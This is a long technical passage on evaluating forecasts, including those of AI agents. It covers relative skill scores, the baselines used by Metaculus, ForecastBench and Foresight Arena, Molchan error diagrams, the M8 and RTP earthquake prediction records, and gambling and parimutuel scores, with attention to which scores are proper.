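Dividing a forecast's Brier score by the baseline's score on the same question can reward forecasters for misreporting what they believe. With a baseline of 10%, a forecaster who believes the risk has doubled to 20% gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3%. In the budget example, where the baseline is 88%, someone who believes 90% would do best to report 99.8%. Ye and colleagues found that dividing by the spread of scores distorts training in a similar way. A proper score stays proper when you add a fixed number or multiply by a fixed positive number, but other rescalings may make it improper. The Forecasting Research Institute has since conceded this point about its Brier Index.

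Dividing one average by another over many questions mostly removes the distortion, because no single outcome changes the denominator much. Rare events need far more questions before this works. *Probabilistic and Alarm-Based Evaluation of a b-Value-Driven Deep Learning Earthquake Forecast* (Köhler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that looks for patterns in the ratio of small quakes to large ones around Japan. Each day, the model gave the chance of a quake of magnitude 5 or more in each 0.1-degree grid square. The baseline was each square's historical rate. From 2020 to 2023, there were 125 target quakes. The average skill score over that period was 0.000682, and it was 0.000197 in the squares where those quakes struck.

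These gains are positive but tiny. The first is a squared error about 0.07% smaller than the baseline's. Köhler and colleagues map the skill square by square, and if they averaged those ratios, the result is hard to interpret. At most 125 of the thousands of squares had a target quake during the test, and in all the others, any model that forecasts less than the historical rate gets a positive score. Scoring only the squares that had a target quake favours models that forecast more. A positive result on both measures is some evidence of a real signal, as Köhler and colleagues argue, but the total information gain over all squares and days would be a cleaner test. The historical rate is also easier to beat because it ignores the clustering of quakes in time.

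Some adjustments for difficulty have the same fault as the ratio. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) divides the scores on each question and day by their standard deviation, which depends on the outcome. For numerical questions, *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) takes the logarithm of each system's weighted interval score relative to the average for the question. The logarithm gives a very large reward for a nearly exact forecast, which favours ranges that are too narrow. These faults matter little in a summary written afterwards, but both adjustments would be poor rules for paying or training forecasters.

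### Where AI tests put zero

Metaculus publishes two scores that differ mainly in their baselines. One, the *Baseline score*, compares a forecast with equal probabilities on every answer. For a yes-or-no question it is 100 × log₂(probability given to the outcome/0.5), which measures the information gained over a coin flip, scaled so that a perfect forecast earns 100. A 90% forecast earns +85 if it is right and −232 if it is wrong. The median score on the site's yes-or-no questions was +17 as of November 2023. Always answering 27% on Liptay and colleagues' questions would average +16, so a score near the median may show little more than knowledge that most of the events asked about don't happen.

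The *Peer score* compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others'. If three people gave probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60% to the outcome that occurred, their Peer scores are +26.2, +8.5 and −34.7. The scores on any question add up to zero. The rule is proper because a forecaster can't change the others' log scores. However, the same forecast scores higher against less accurate forecasters.

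Metaculus awards tournament prizes in proportion to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score, and a negative total wins nothing. A forecaster who has fallen behind therefore has little to lose by gambling. Metaculus still considers this prize rule essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

A score of zero is easier to interpret when the baseline is a named group. In Metaculus's contests between bots and professional forecasters, zero means a tie with the professionals. Wilson reports that the team of top bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026, and −0.26, nearly a tie, in summer 2026. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 that summer, so the choice of bots affected the score far more than the progress since spring did.

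ForecastBench has a harder task because its entrants answer different questions, sometimes years apart. It therefore adjusts for difficulty:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For questions from prediction platforms, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. In the budget example, the agent's Brier score is 0.0100 and the market's is 0.0049, so the agent is 0.0051 worse than the market before the average is added back. Questions built from data series have no market price, so ForecastBench fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster's effect and a question's effect.

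Subtracting the same number from everyone's score on a question can change a ranking only if people answer different questions. According to Dominus, in simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. The method is weakest when it compares entrants who share no questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they were compared entirely through other models. Good Judgment also objects to this extrapolation in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, though it sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer.

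Adding back the average difficulty also makes scores harder to compare over time. The superforecasters' market forecasts date from July 2024 and are 0.0173 better than the market price. Dominus found that their published Brier Index on market questions still fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because the average difficulty of the question pool had risen by 37%. The 0.0173 margin is more useful to readers following the index over time.

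Foresight Arena, a benchmark that records forecasts on a public blockchain, puts zero at the market price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, define its *Alpha Score* as the market's Brier score minus the agent's. They take the price b from the market Polymarket at the deadline for submissions. Agents submit a coded version of their forecasts before the deadline and reveal them afterwards, so they can't copy one another. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

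(b − q)² − (p − q)²,

so an agent gains only by being closer to the truth than the market.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov state that the Alpha Score is strictly proper. Their proof is for the Brier score, but the claim follows because the market's part of the formula doesn't contain the agent's forecast. The claim also requires that the agent can't move the market price. If the market was correctly at 60% and an agent pushed it to 70% just before the deadline, an honest forecast of 60% would earn an expected score of 0.01. The benchmark uses heavily traded markets, where such a push would be expensive.

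An edge of 0.01 is also hard to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that confirming a true edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and confirming an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. Even 0.02 is ambitious, because an agent that always knew the true chance would reach it only if the market were off by about 14 percentage points on a typical question. The leaderboard in their paper is simulated and uses real models' names as placeholders, so it contains no evidence about those models.

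### When the baseline fails

A proper score with a weak baseline still rewards honest forecasts, but it also rewards people just for taking part. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Metaculus's old points system guaranteed forecasters points on many questions even if they were as wrong as possible. Someone who only wanted points would enter all of those questions without researching them.

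A baseline taken from a short record is uncertain. With 22 successes in 25 years, the true rate of on-time budgets could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. For an on-time budget, the agent's 90% forecast gains 0.251 nats against a 70% baseline and loses 0.065 against a 96% one. If the parliament had met all 25 deadlines, which would happen 4% of the time at a true rate of 88%, the baseline would be 100%, and the first late budget would give an infinite gain to everyone who had forecast less than 100%. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which turns 22 out of 25 into 23 out of 27, or 85%. Using records from similar parliaments would help more.

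Choosing the baseline after the results are known is worse, because a developer can then report the 0.588 and leave out the −0.033. Using the frequency among the test questions is a subtler version of the same mistake. No forecaster could have known that frequency, and it gives the baseline an advantage of about half a nat over the whole test. That is negligible over 1,417 questions, but over ten it lowers the average score by 0.05 nats. The scorer should publish p0 for every question before the forecasts come in, together with the method and the date of the data.

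Copying the crowd's forecast is a different problem, because that forecast may be excellent. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. It ranked first among AI models on those questions. ForecastBench (2025) also describes scoring open market questions against the crowd's forecast until they resolve, which gives a copier nearly perfect marks. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions to discourage copying.

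A forecaster that copies the market price gets credit for the market's knowledge if the baseline is a coin flip or a past frequency, but gets zero if the baseline is the price it copied. Dominus calculated that an entrant who submitted the price shown on ForecastBench unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Part of that shortfall comes from the ten days of news between the price shown and the price on the due date.

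## Scoring alarms with the error diagram

The scores described so far all need a probability, a range or a distribution, but some agents only issue warnings. An agent that watches fifty countries for the start of a conflict might flag three of them in March and none in April. A scorer can compare that record with a baseline by plotting two numbers on an *error diagram*, also called a Molchan diagram after the seismologist G. Molchan, who developed it for earthquake prediction.

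An *alarm* is a yes-or-no statement that a target event will fall in a given window, which here means one country in one month. The *miss rate*, n, is the share of target events that fell outside every alarm. The *alarm coverage*, τ (the Greek letter tau), is the share of the baseline's expected events that the alarms take in:

τ = (expected events in the windows under alarm)/(expected events in all windows).

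If the baseline gives a country a 5% monthly chance of a new conflict, each month the country is under alarm adds 0.05 to the top line.

### Drawing the diagram

The error diagram plots coverage on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. An agent that never warns is at the top left, with no coverage and every event missed. An agent that always warns is at the bottom right. The best position is the bottom left, where an agent catches every event with almost no coverage.

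A guesser lands, on average, on the straight diagonal line from top left to bottom right. Suppose an agent picks windows at random until its alarms take in 30% of the expected events. If the baseline is right, about 30% of the actual events will fall inside those alarms and 70% outside. The same reasoning works at any coverage, so for a guesser

n = 1 − τ.

For the ten court rulings in the first section, a guesser who names one week of the year has a coverage of 2% and an expected miss rate of 98%. Naming a quarter gives 25% and 75%, and naming the whole year gives 100% and 0%. Widening the alarms raises the hit rate from 2% to 100%, but it only moves the guesser down the diagonal. Anna, who named the whole year each time, is at its bottom end.

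A scorer can measure skill as distance below the diagonal, using the gap 1 − n − τ. The gap is 0 on the diagonal and 1 for a perfect record. Ben caught half of the rulings, so his n is 0.50, and his τ is 0.25, which gives a gap of 0.25. Chloe's gap is 0.18. If every week of the earthquake contest in China had the same base rate, the Texas team's warnings covered 73% of the expected quakes and missed 7% of the actual ones, for a gap of 0.20. *Earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) interprets the gap as the share of events that a method predicted by something other than luck.

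A skilled agent gains nothing by adding alarms at random. Suppose an agent has 20% coverage and a 50% miss rate, then adds random alarms that cover half of the remaining expected events. Its coverage rises to 60% and its miss rate falls to 25% on average, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15.

### Why coverage counts expected events

Measuring coverage as the share of country-months under alarm, or the share of a map, would be simpler, but it would reward agents for knowing where trouble usually happens, which the baseline already includes.

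Suppose five of the fifty countries are volatile, each with a 5% chance of a new conflict each month. Fifteen are uneasy, at 1.25%, and thirty are calm, at about 0.2%. Over two years, the expected number of new conflicts under the baseline is 6 in the volatile countries, 4.5 in the uneasy ones and 1.5 in the calm ones, or 12 in all. Suppose 12 start. One agent keeps a permanent alarm on the five volatile countries. A more selective agent issues alarms for 30 country-months in volatile countries, 60 in uneasy ones and 72 in calm ones. Each agent catches six conflicts.

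| | Permanent alarm on five countries | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Country-months under alarm, out of 1,200 | 120 | 162 |
| Conflicts caught | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Coverage by country-months | 10% | 13.5% |
| Coverage by expected conflicts | 50% | 20% |
| Gap by country-months | 0.40 | 0.365 |
| Gap by expected conflicts | 0 | 0.30 |

The permanent alarm looks like the better record when alarms are measured in country-months, even though anyone who knew the history of past conflicts could have issued it. When alarms are measured in expected conflicts, it falls exactly on the diagonal, which represents no skill.

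*Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan, 2008) proves that all guessing strategies fall on the diagonal only when the weights are proportional to the rate of target events. Under any other weights, some guessing strategies fall below the diagonal and look skilled. *Earthquake Prediction* (2008) describes a permanent alarm in part of a region as "optimal and trivial at once", since an agent with no information beyond the base rates can do no better. Molchan also allows weights by population, which suit studies of the social cost of alarms, but the diagonal then no longer marks guessing.

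Seismologists still often weight by area, which can make a large difference to the results. Mousavi, Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating b-Value and Background Seismicity Rate for Spatial Earthquake Forecasting*, measure coverage in northern Iran as a share of map squares. When alarms covered less than a tenth of the map, those on the squares with the highest past earthquake rates caught five to six times as many quakes as randomly placed alarms would. This mostly confirms that quakes recur along the same faults.

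A forecast's apparent skill also depends on the size of the map. Kagan (2008), in *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, found that a forecast built from smoothed past quakes did about 5 to 10 times better than a uniform guess in two western Pacific regions. He estimates 10 to 25 times for the whole world, which has more quiet territory to rule out. Likewise, adding fifty peaceful countries to the agent's list would halve the permanent alarm's coverage by country-months, to 5%, but would hardly change its coverage by expected conflicts. For regions with a lot of quiet territory, Kagan prefers to use the forecast rate of events as the diagram's baseline.

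A sound baseline is hard to beat. *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) examined a ten-year experiment with quakes of magnitude 5 and above in California. Neither a pattern-recognition model nor the national hazard map did significantly better than a smoothed map of past quakes. Many AI forecasts have not been tested against even an easy baseline. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 141 papers and found that only 66.9% compared their model with any baseline, usually another machine-learning model or a constant random rate.

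### From probabilities to a curve

The diagram also works for agents that give probabilities. The scorer picks a threshold, treats every forecast above it as an alarm, and plots the resulting point. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve from the top left to the bottom right.

The threshold should apply to the ratio of the agent's probability to the baseline's, p/p0. Molchan shows that raising an alarm wherever this ratio exceeds a constant gives the lowest possible miss rate for each level of coverage. If the selective agent had supplied probabilities and the table above used a threshold of 1.5, other thresholds might give these results.

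| Alarm when p/p0 is at least | Coverage | Conflicts caught | Miss rate | Gap | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 3 of 12 | 75% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 6 of 12 | 50% | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 of 12 | 17% | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 100% | 12 of 12 | 0% | 0 | 1.0 |

Zechar and Jordan's *area skill score* reduces the curve to one number by measuring the area above it. A perfect forecaster scores 1, the worst possible forecaster scores 0, and guessing scores ½ on average. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives 0.72. Some researchers rescale the score so that guessing earns 0, which changes 0.72 to 0.44, so readers need to know which version a paper uses. The score gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels at which nobody would act.

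The *probability gain* is the share of events caught divided by the coverage, (1 − n)/τ. It is the ratio of the number of events the alarms caught to the number that random alarms with the same coverage would catch on average. A guesser's gain averages 1 at every threshold, but it is very noisy at low coverage because the divisor is close to zero. With 12 conflicts, the standard deviation of a guesser's gain is about 0.6 at a coverage of 20% and about 9 at a coverage of 0.1%. If an agent's alarms cover 0.1% of the expected conflicts and catch one of the 12, the gain is 83. A guesser would get this result about 1% of the time, so someone who tries many thresholds or compares many agents will eventually see it. The scorer should therefore choose the coverage at which to report the gain before seeing any results.

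### Testing a record against luck

Zechar and Jordan test a single set of alarms with the binomial distribution. If the alarms are guesses, each target event has a chance τ of falling inside one. The probability that h or more out of N events do so is

P = Σ C(N, k) τᵏ (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = h to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of N. A small P means that guessing is a poor explanation of the record. Applied to the court rulings, the formula gives the 8% for Ben and the 1.5% for Chloe in the first section. For the conflicts, it gives 61% for the permanent alarm and 1.9% for the selective agent, although both caught six out of 12.

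The binomial formula assumes that events are independent, which clustered events are not, and that a window can hold any number of them. In the contest in China, a week counted only once however many quakes it had, and half of the weeks had at least one. The formula would therefore give the Texas record a 6% chance of arising by luck, when the correct figure is under 2%.

The M8 algorithm is one of the longest-running real cases. It detects patterns such as a rise in the number of smaller quakes, and its developers have used it since 1992 to predict quakes of magnitude 8 and above in real time. The test covers 262 overlapping circles, each with a radius of 668 kilometres, along the Pacific rim and the belt from the Alps to the Himalayas. Every six months, M8 sets the alarm in each circle to on or off.

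Molchan and Romashkova counted 18 target quakes from 1992 to 2009, and the alarms caught 10 of them. To find the coverage, they needed the rate of great quakes in each circle, but such quakes are too rare to measure this directly. So they counted about 8,500 quakes of magnitude 5.5 and above and extrapolated upward, using each region's ratio of small quakes to large ones. This gave a coverage of 32.5%. Allowing for error in those counts gave an upper estimate of 35.4%.

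A guesser with 32.5% coverage would catch 5.9 of the 18 on average. The formula gives a 3.7% chance of catching 10 or more, or 6.4% at the upper estimate, and both figures match Molchan and Romashkova's table. The gap is 0.23 at the first coverage and 0.20 at the second, so M8 seems to have predicted about a fifth of the great quakes other than by luck. The probability gain is only 1.7 or 1.6. *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity*, an earlier paper, put M8's gain at 3 to 10, but it counted coverage as a share of time.

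These results depend on choices that a reasonable person could make differently. The next table applies the formula to several of them.

| Choice | Caught | Coverage | Chance of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10 of 18 | 32.5% | 3.7% |
| Upper estimate of coverage | 10 of 18 | 35.4% | 6.4% |
| Same ratio of small to large quakes in every region | 10 of 18 | 38.8% | 11% |
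| Count a 1995 quake later revised from 8.0 to 7.9 | 11 of 19 | 32.5% | 2.0% |
| Raise the upper magnitude limit from 8.5 to 8.7 | 11 of 21 | 32.5% | 4.7% |
| Also count the 2004 Sumatra quake, as a miss | 11 of 22 | 32.5% | 6.7% |

The third row shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Small quakes are unusually common around Tonga and the Mariana Islands, where M8 also had more alarms than average. A baseline that doesn't correct for this overestimates the number of great quakes there and so overstates M8's coverage.

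The upper magnitude limit is a separate problem, because M8's rules set none and Molchan and Romashkova chose 8.5 after the quakes had happened. Their reason was sensible, since M8's circles are sized for quakes just above 8 and the 2004 Sumatra quake had a magnitude of about 9. But a target definition written in 1992 would have fixed the limit in advance.

M8's record also looked better early on. According to the earlier paper, M8 had predicted seven of eight great quakes by July 2002. In Molchan and Romashkova's list, it predicted six of nine up to that date and four of nine afterwards, when guessing would have caught about three. The evidence that M8 has some skill is therefore modest. Two more misses in a row would weaken it considerably, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of target events, regardless of the number of alarms.

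Coverage depends only on relative rates, so a baseline that doubles every country's risk leaves it unchanged. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis*, recalculated M8's coverage from just 63 great quakes between 1900 and 1984 and got 32% instead of 32.5%. The chance of doing as well by luck was 3.2% instead of 3.7%.

The formula applies to one set of alarms that the forecaster fixed in advance. If a developer tries many settings and reports the best, the calculated probability is too small. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data*, searched hundreds of thousands of settings for an alarm system in Taiwan, then tested the chosen ones on separate data. Mohammadigheymasi, Mousavi and Pombo (2026), in *ANADEF*, studied whether a map of stress in the rock under south-western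 Iran improved on a map of past quakes, and chose the alarm thresholds that worked best on the 55 test quakes. To account for this, they shuffled the stress map many times and chose the best thresholds again for each shuffled version, so that the shuffled maps benefited from the same tuning. Shuffled maps did at least as well as the real one 1.2% of the time when the team shuffled square by square, but 5.7% when the shuffling preserved the map's spatial patterns. The second comparison is fairer because neighbouring squares resemble each other in the real map too.

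### What an alarm costs

A significant record may still be useless to the person who receives the alarms. Molchan treats the choice of alarms as a decision with two costs. If a is the loss from each missed event and b is the cost of keeping one window under alarm, the best strategy is to raise an alarm whenever

p ≥ b/a,

where p is the chance of an event in that window given everything the forecaster knows. An alarm costs b for certain and saves a with probability p, so it pays for itself once p × a reaches b. The cost b can differ from place to place, and so can the threshold.

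Suppose an aid agency spends $50,000 to prepare for a conflict in one country for one month, and loses an extra $1 million if a conflict starts when it is unprepared. Its threshold is 5%. The base rate in the volatile countries already reaches that threshold, so the agency should prepare there unless an agent has evidence that the risk is lower than usual. In a calm country, an agent would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 25 to justify preparing. If preparation cost only $10,000, the threshold would be 1%, and the agency should keep a standing alarm for both the volatile and the uneasy countries.

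Molchan's rule for action ranks windows by p, while the curve on the error diagram ranks them by p/p0. An agent that correctly raises its forecast for a calm country from 0.2% to 2% has shown a lot of skill, but the aid agency should not act on it. Acting on the selective agent's 162 alarms would have cost the agency $8.1 million, while acting on the permanent alarm, which took no skill, would have cost $6 million. Either would have saved $6 million.

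Molchan and Romashkova concede that a user for M8 is also hard to find, because each alarm zone is about 1,300 kilometres across. They argue that the test still answers the scientific question of whether great quakes are predictable at all. Anyone publishing alarms for other people to act on should publish the probabilities too, because users with different costs need different thresholds.

### Watching fifty countries

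To score the conflict agent this way, the scorer needs a fixed list of countries, a source that says when a conflict has started, and a baseline probability for every country in every month. The scorer then records an alarm or no alarm for all 1,200 country-months. Several details affect the result:

- Silence counts as "no alarm". If the agent breaks down for a month, any conflict that starts that month is a miss.
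- Each month that a warning covers adds to the coverage, but two overlapping alarms for the same month add to it only once.
- A country already at war can't start the same conflict again, so its months leave the list for every agent until the war ends.
- A conflict in a country outside the list counts neither for nor against the agent.

The last rule often causes arguments. Molchan and Romashkova complain that critics of M8 in Italy counted quakes outside the monitored zone as failures because users cared about those quakes. A scorer may well decide that the list is too short to be useful, but should report that separately and not change the miss rate.

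With only 12 events, one disputed case can change the conclusion. If the source reclassifies one of the selective agent's six hits as a riot, and a conflict outside the agent's alarms replaces it on the list, the chance of doing as well by luck rises from 1.9% to 7.3%. If the agent kept up the same rate for another two years and caught 12 of 24, that chance would fall to about 0.1%. A scorer who can't wait that long can add countries or choose a more common target event, such as the first month with 25 or more deaths. Graham, Bayona and colleagues (2024) report that pyCSEP, an open-source toolkit for testing earthquake forecasts, recently added the evaluation of alarm-based models, though a scorer would have to adapt it to countries.

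The diagram doesn't show how many alarms were false. *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) treats the share of alarms that succeed and the share of events predicted as separate measures, and they can differ greatly. The selective agent caught half of the conflicts, but at least 156 of its 162 monthly alarms were false. Reporting the share of successful alarms as well takes one more line.

The diagram also doesn't test calibration. If an agent multiplied all its probabilities by five, the windows would stay in the same order, so the curve, the area skill score and the gain at each level of coverage wouldn't change. An agent that says 50% when it should say 10% can therefore have an excellent diagram and a very poor log score. When probabilities are available, the scorer should compute both the diagram and the log score.

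The method also fails when nobody has agreed on a territory. Some forecasters issue only positive alarms, choosing the place and period each time, so a scorer can't tell which events they missed or what their silence meant. Scoring those alarms as bets avoids the problem, because a bet needs odds only for the window the forecaster names.

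## Scoring forecasts as bets

In 2010, the statistician Jiancang Zhuang introduced a *gambling score* for forecasters who choose when and where to issue warnings. Zhuang explains in *Gambler's scores for earthquake prediction* that many such predictions are "wildcards" from researchers who lack the time to watch a region continuously or are still developing a method. The score treats the forecaster as a gambler and the baseline as the house that sets the odds.

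### Odds set by the baseline

The forecaster stakes one credit that an event will fall in a stated window. If none does, the forecaster loses the credit. If one does, the forecaster wins

(1 − p0)/p0

credits. The prize is 9 credits when p0 is 10%, and 0.05 when p0 is 95%. If the true chance of the event is q, the forecaster expects to make

q × (1 − p0)/p0 − (1 − q) = q/p0 − 1

credits per bet. This is zero whenever the baseline is right, however wide or narrow the window. Someone who bets on 95% windows needs 19 hits to make up for one miss. A forecaster can also bet on "no", for a prize of p0/(1 − p0).

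These odds put the three forecasters of court rulings from the first section in the right order.

| Forecaster | Base rate of window | Prize per hit | Hits | Misses | Total credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (a year) | 100% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben (a quarter) | 25% | 3 | 5 | 5 | +10 |
| Chloe (a week) | 1.9% | 51 | 2 | 8 | +94 |

Chloe's total depends heavily on luck. With one hit she would have made 42 credits, and with none she would have lost 10.

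### Reverse Tracing of Precursors

The same sensitivity determined the verdict on Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP), an algorithm for predicting large earthquakes that made international news in 2003, when its developers claimed two successes. RTP searches the record of small quakes for a long chain of events close together in space and time. It then checks the area around the chain for earlier warning signs, such as rising activity or tighter clustering. If enough of 64 indicators pass their thresholds, it declares an alarm, usually for nine months, for the area within 50 to 100 kilometres of the chain.

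Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, scored all 29 RTP alarms that the developers had announced by 2009 for Japan, California, Italy and the north Pacific. RTP never produces a forecast that a place is safe, so Zechar and Zhuang treated the absence of an alarm as no bet. They estimated p0 by counting past quakes of the target size in each alarm's area and assuming a steady rate, which gave chances from 1% to 29%.

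Four of the alarms were disputed:

- The developers first presented the Japanese alarm of March 2003 as a success in hindsight, for a quake that had struck in May. They gave no magnitude range or duration, but later counted it as a prediction of the magnitude 8.0 Tokachi-oki quake that September.
- A memo about California spoke of "preparing for a major earthquake" and defined neither the time window nor the target. A magnitude 6.5 quake struck near San Simeon in December 2003.
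- An Italian alarm called for magnitude 5.5 or more on the moment scale. The quake that came measured 5.7 on the local scale but 5.2 on the moment scale.
- The developers declared a Japanese alarm after the quake it was supposed to predict, because their earthquake data had arrived late.

Zechar and Zhuang scored the record twice. On a loose reading, they counted all four alarms as hits, and on a strict reading, they ignored three and counted the Italian alarm as false.

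| Alarm and starting date | p0 | Credits, loose reading | Credits, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, March 2003 | 29.1% | +2.43 | ignored |
| California, May 2003 | 2.3% | +43.07 | ignored |
| Italy, February 2004 | 17.6% | +4.69 | −1.00 |
| Japan, June 2005 | 2.6% | +37.38 | ignored |
| Japan, September 2006 | 16.2% | +5.18 | +5.18 |
| North Pacific, July 2007 | 6.4% | +14.67 | +14.67 |
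| 23 other alarms, all false | 1% to 23% | −23.00 | −23.00 |
| **Total** | | **+84.42** | **−4.15** |

The Californian alarm accounts for just under half of the gap between the two totals, and the late Japanese alarm accounts for most of the rest. Without the Californian alarm, the loose total would be +41.35, and without either alarm it would be +3.97.

The 43 credits also depend on numbers that were not in the memo. Zechar and Zhuang assumed that the forecast covered quakes of magnitude 6.4 and above over 299 days. Seismologists often reserve "major" for magnitude 7 and above, and by that definition the San Simeon quake was too small and the forecast missed. If the developers had meant 5.5 and above, p0 would have been about 17%, assuming that quakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, and the hit would have earned 5 credits.

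To test whether the totals could be due to luck, Zechar and Zhuang simulated a million gamblers who bet "yes" on each RTP alarm with probability p0 and "no" otherwise. Fewer than 0.009% of them beat RTP under the loose reading, but nearly 94% did under the strict reading.

Molchan and Romashkova object that this test keeps the quakes fixed and varies the bets, so it shows only whether cancelling some alarms at random would have helped. Testing whether RTP's hits were lucky requires keeping the alarms fixed and varying the quakes. The published values of p0 allow a rough version of that test. If the baseline is right and the alarms are independent, the 26 alarms in the strict reading should have had 1.9 hits by chance, and they had two. The total on such bets has a standard deviation of about 28 credits, so a loss of 4.15 is almost no evidence about skill. The 29 alarms in the loose reading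 should have had 2.3 hits by chance, and six or more would occur about 2% of the time. That is some evidence for RTP, but only if one accepts all four disputed hits. Molchan and Romashkova think any statistical verdict on so short a record is premature.

Seven large quakes, including the one at L'Aquila in 2009, struck inside RTP's study regions but outside every alarm, and these misses did not lower RTP's score. Zechar and Zhuang defend this by arguing that nobody could say how large a window each absence of an alarm covered. But a gambling score then judges only the bets a forecaster chose to make, so someone who predicts one quake well and misses the next seven can have an excellent score.

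### Weights, windows and rates

Molchan and Romashkova object more broadly that the scorer can raise or lower the result without changing the forecasts, for example by changing the size of the stake. Staking one credit on every bet is one of many fair rules, and it gives rare events very large weight. In another rule from their family, the forecaster stakes p0(1 − p0) credits and wins (1 − p0)², so no hit can earn more than one credit. The expected return under the baseline is still zero. Under this rule, RTP scores about +3.3 on the loose reading and +0.08 on the strict one, where one-credit stakes gave a small loss.

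Splitting an alarm into shorter bets also changes its weight in the score. Suppose an alarm lasts nine months, with a 1% chance of a quake in each month, and one quake occurs. As a single bet, the alarm has a p0 of 8.6% and wins 10.6 credits. As nine monthly bets, it wins 99 credits and loses 8, for a net gain of 91. The forecaster has said the same thing in both cases, but the split alarm outweighs nearly everything else in the record.

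Errors in the baseline affect this score more than the error diagram, where doubling every rate leaves alarm coverage unchanged. Doubling a small p0 roughly halves the prize for a hit. In Zechar and Zhuang's tables, the daily quake rate for the first Japanese alarm implies a p0 of 3.4%, but the printed p0 is 29.1%, so one of the two printed figures must be wrong. If the 29.1% is wrong, the hit was worth 28.5 credits instead of 2.43. Molchan and Romashkova found that every version of the score showed some skill for the M8 algorithm, but they trust its hits and alarm coverage more than the score.

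Anyone scoring an AI agent's irregular warnings this way should therefore fix p0, the stake and the window in advance. A minimum p0 of 1%, for example, would also limit a single hit to 99 credits.

### Why probability bets reward exaggeration

Zhuang extended the score to forecasters who give probabilities. As Zechar and Zhuang (2014) describe it in *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts*, a forecaster who says p divides one credit, staking p on "yes" and 1 − p on "no". If the event happens, the forecaster loses the 1 − p and wins p(1 − p0)/p0, which simplifies to a net return of

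p/p0 − 1.

If it doesn't happen, the net return is (1 − p)/(1 − p0) − 1. When the true chance is q, the expected return is therefore

q × p/p0 + (1 − q)(1 − p)/(1 − p0) − 1 = (p − p0)(q − p0)/(p0(1 − p0)).

Copying the baseline earns zero, as it should. But the expected return is linear in p, so if q is above p0, it keeps rising until p reaches 100%, and if q is below p0, it keeps rising until p reaches 0. Suppose the baseline is 20% and the forecaster knows that the chance is 30%. Saying 30% earns an expected 0.0625 credits, while saying 100% earns an expected 0.5. The formula therefore rewards the forecaster only for knowing whether the chance is above or below the baseline, not by how much.

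Another odd property of the score is that two forecasters can each beat the other by the same amount. Suppose two events both happen. Forecaster A gave the first a 50% chance and the second 20%, and forecaster B gave them 20% and 50%. With B as the house, A wins 1.5 credits on the first event and loses 0.6 on the second, for a net gain of 0.9. With A as the house, B also gains 0.9.

### Sharing a pot

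Zechar and Zhuang answered this paradox with a *parimutuel* score, named after the racetrack system in which winning bettors share the money staked. Each of k forecasters stakes one credit, divided between "yes" and "no" according to its probability. When the outcome is known, the forecasters share the pot in proportion to what they staked on that outcome. If three forecasters gave that outcome 90%, 80% and 60%, their net returns are +0.17, +0.04 and −0.22. The arithmetic is the same as for the fixed-odds score, with the forecasters' average probability as p0.

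The method avoids disputes over which baseline to use. It also handles incomplete forecasts, because a forecaster who leaves part of a map blank places no bets there. A forecaster can lose at most one credit on a bet and win at most k − 1, so one lucky hit cannot dominate the record as it did for RTP. In the five-year Californian experiment, the forecast of main shocks that scored best under this method was also the best in earlier comparisons by information gain.

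Zechar and Zhuang also hoped to avoid the log score's harshness. They cite a case in which forecast A gives high probabilities to 99 of 100 earthquakes and a minute one to the last, while forecast B gives middling probabilities to all 100. The log score can rank B higher, which they find unsatisfying, but only in extreme cases. If A gave 90% to each of the 99 and B gave 50% to all 100, A would score lower only if its last probability was below about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. Any sensible minimum probability would prevent that.

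Serafini and colleagues proved that the parimutuel score is improper with three or more forecasters. Suppose the true chance is 30%, and three forecasters say 40%, 30% and 10%. Their average is 26.7%, so the formula above gives these expected returns:

| Forecast | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 40% | +0.023 |
| 30% (the truth) | +0.006 |
| 10% | −0.028 |

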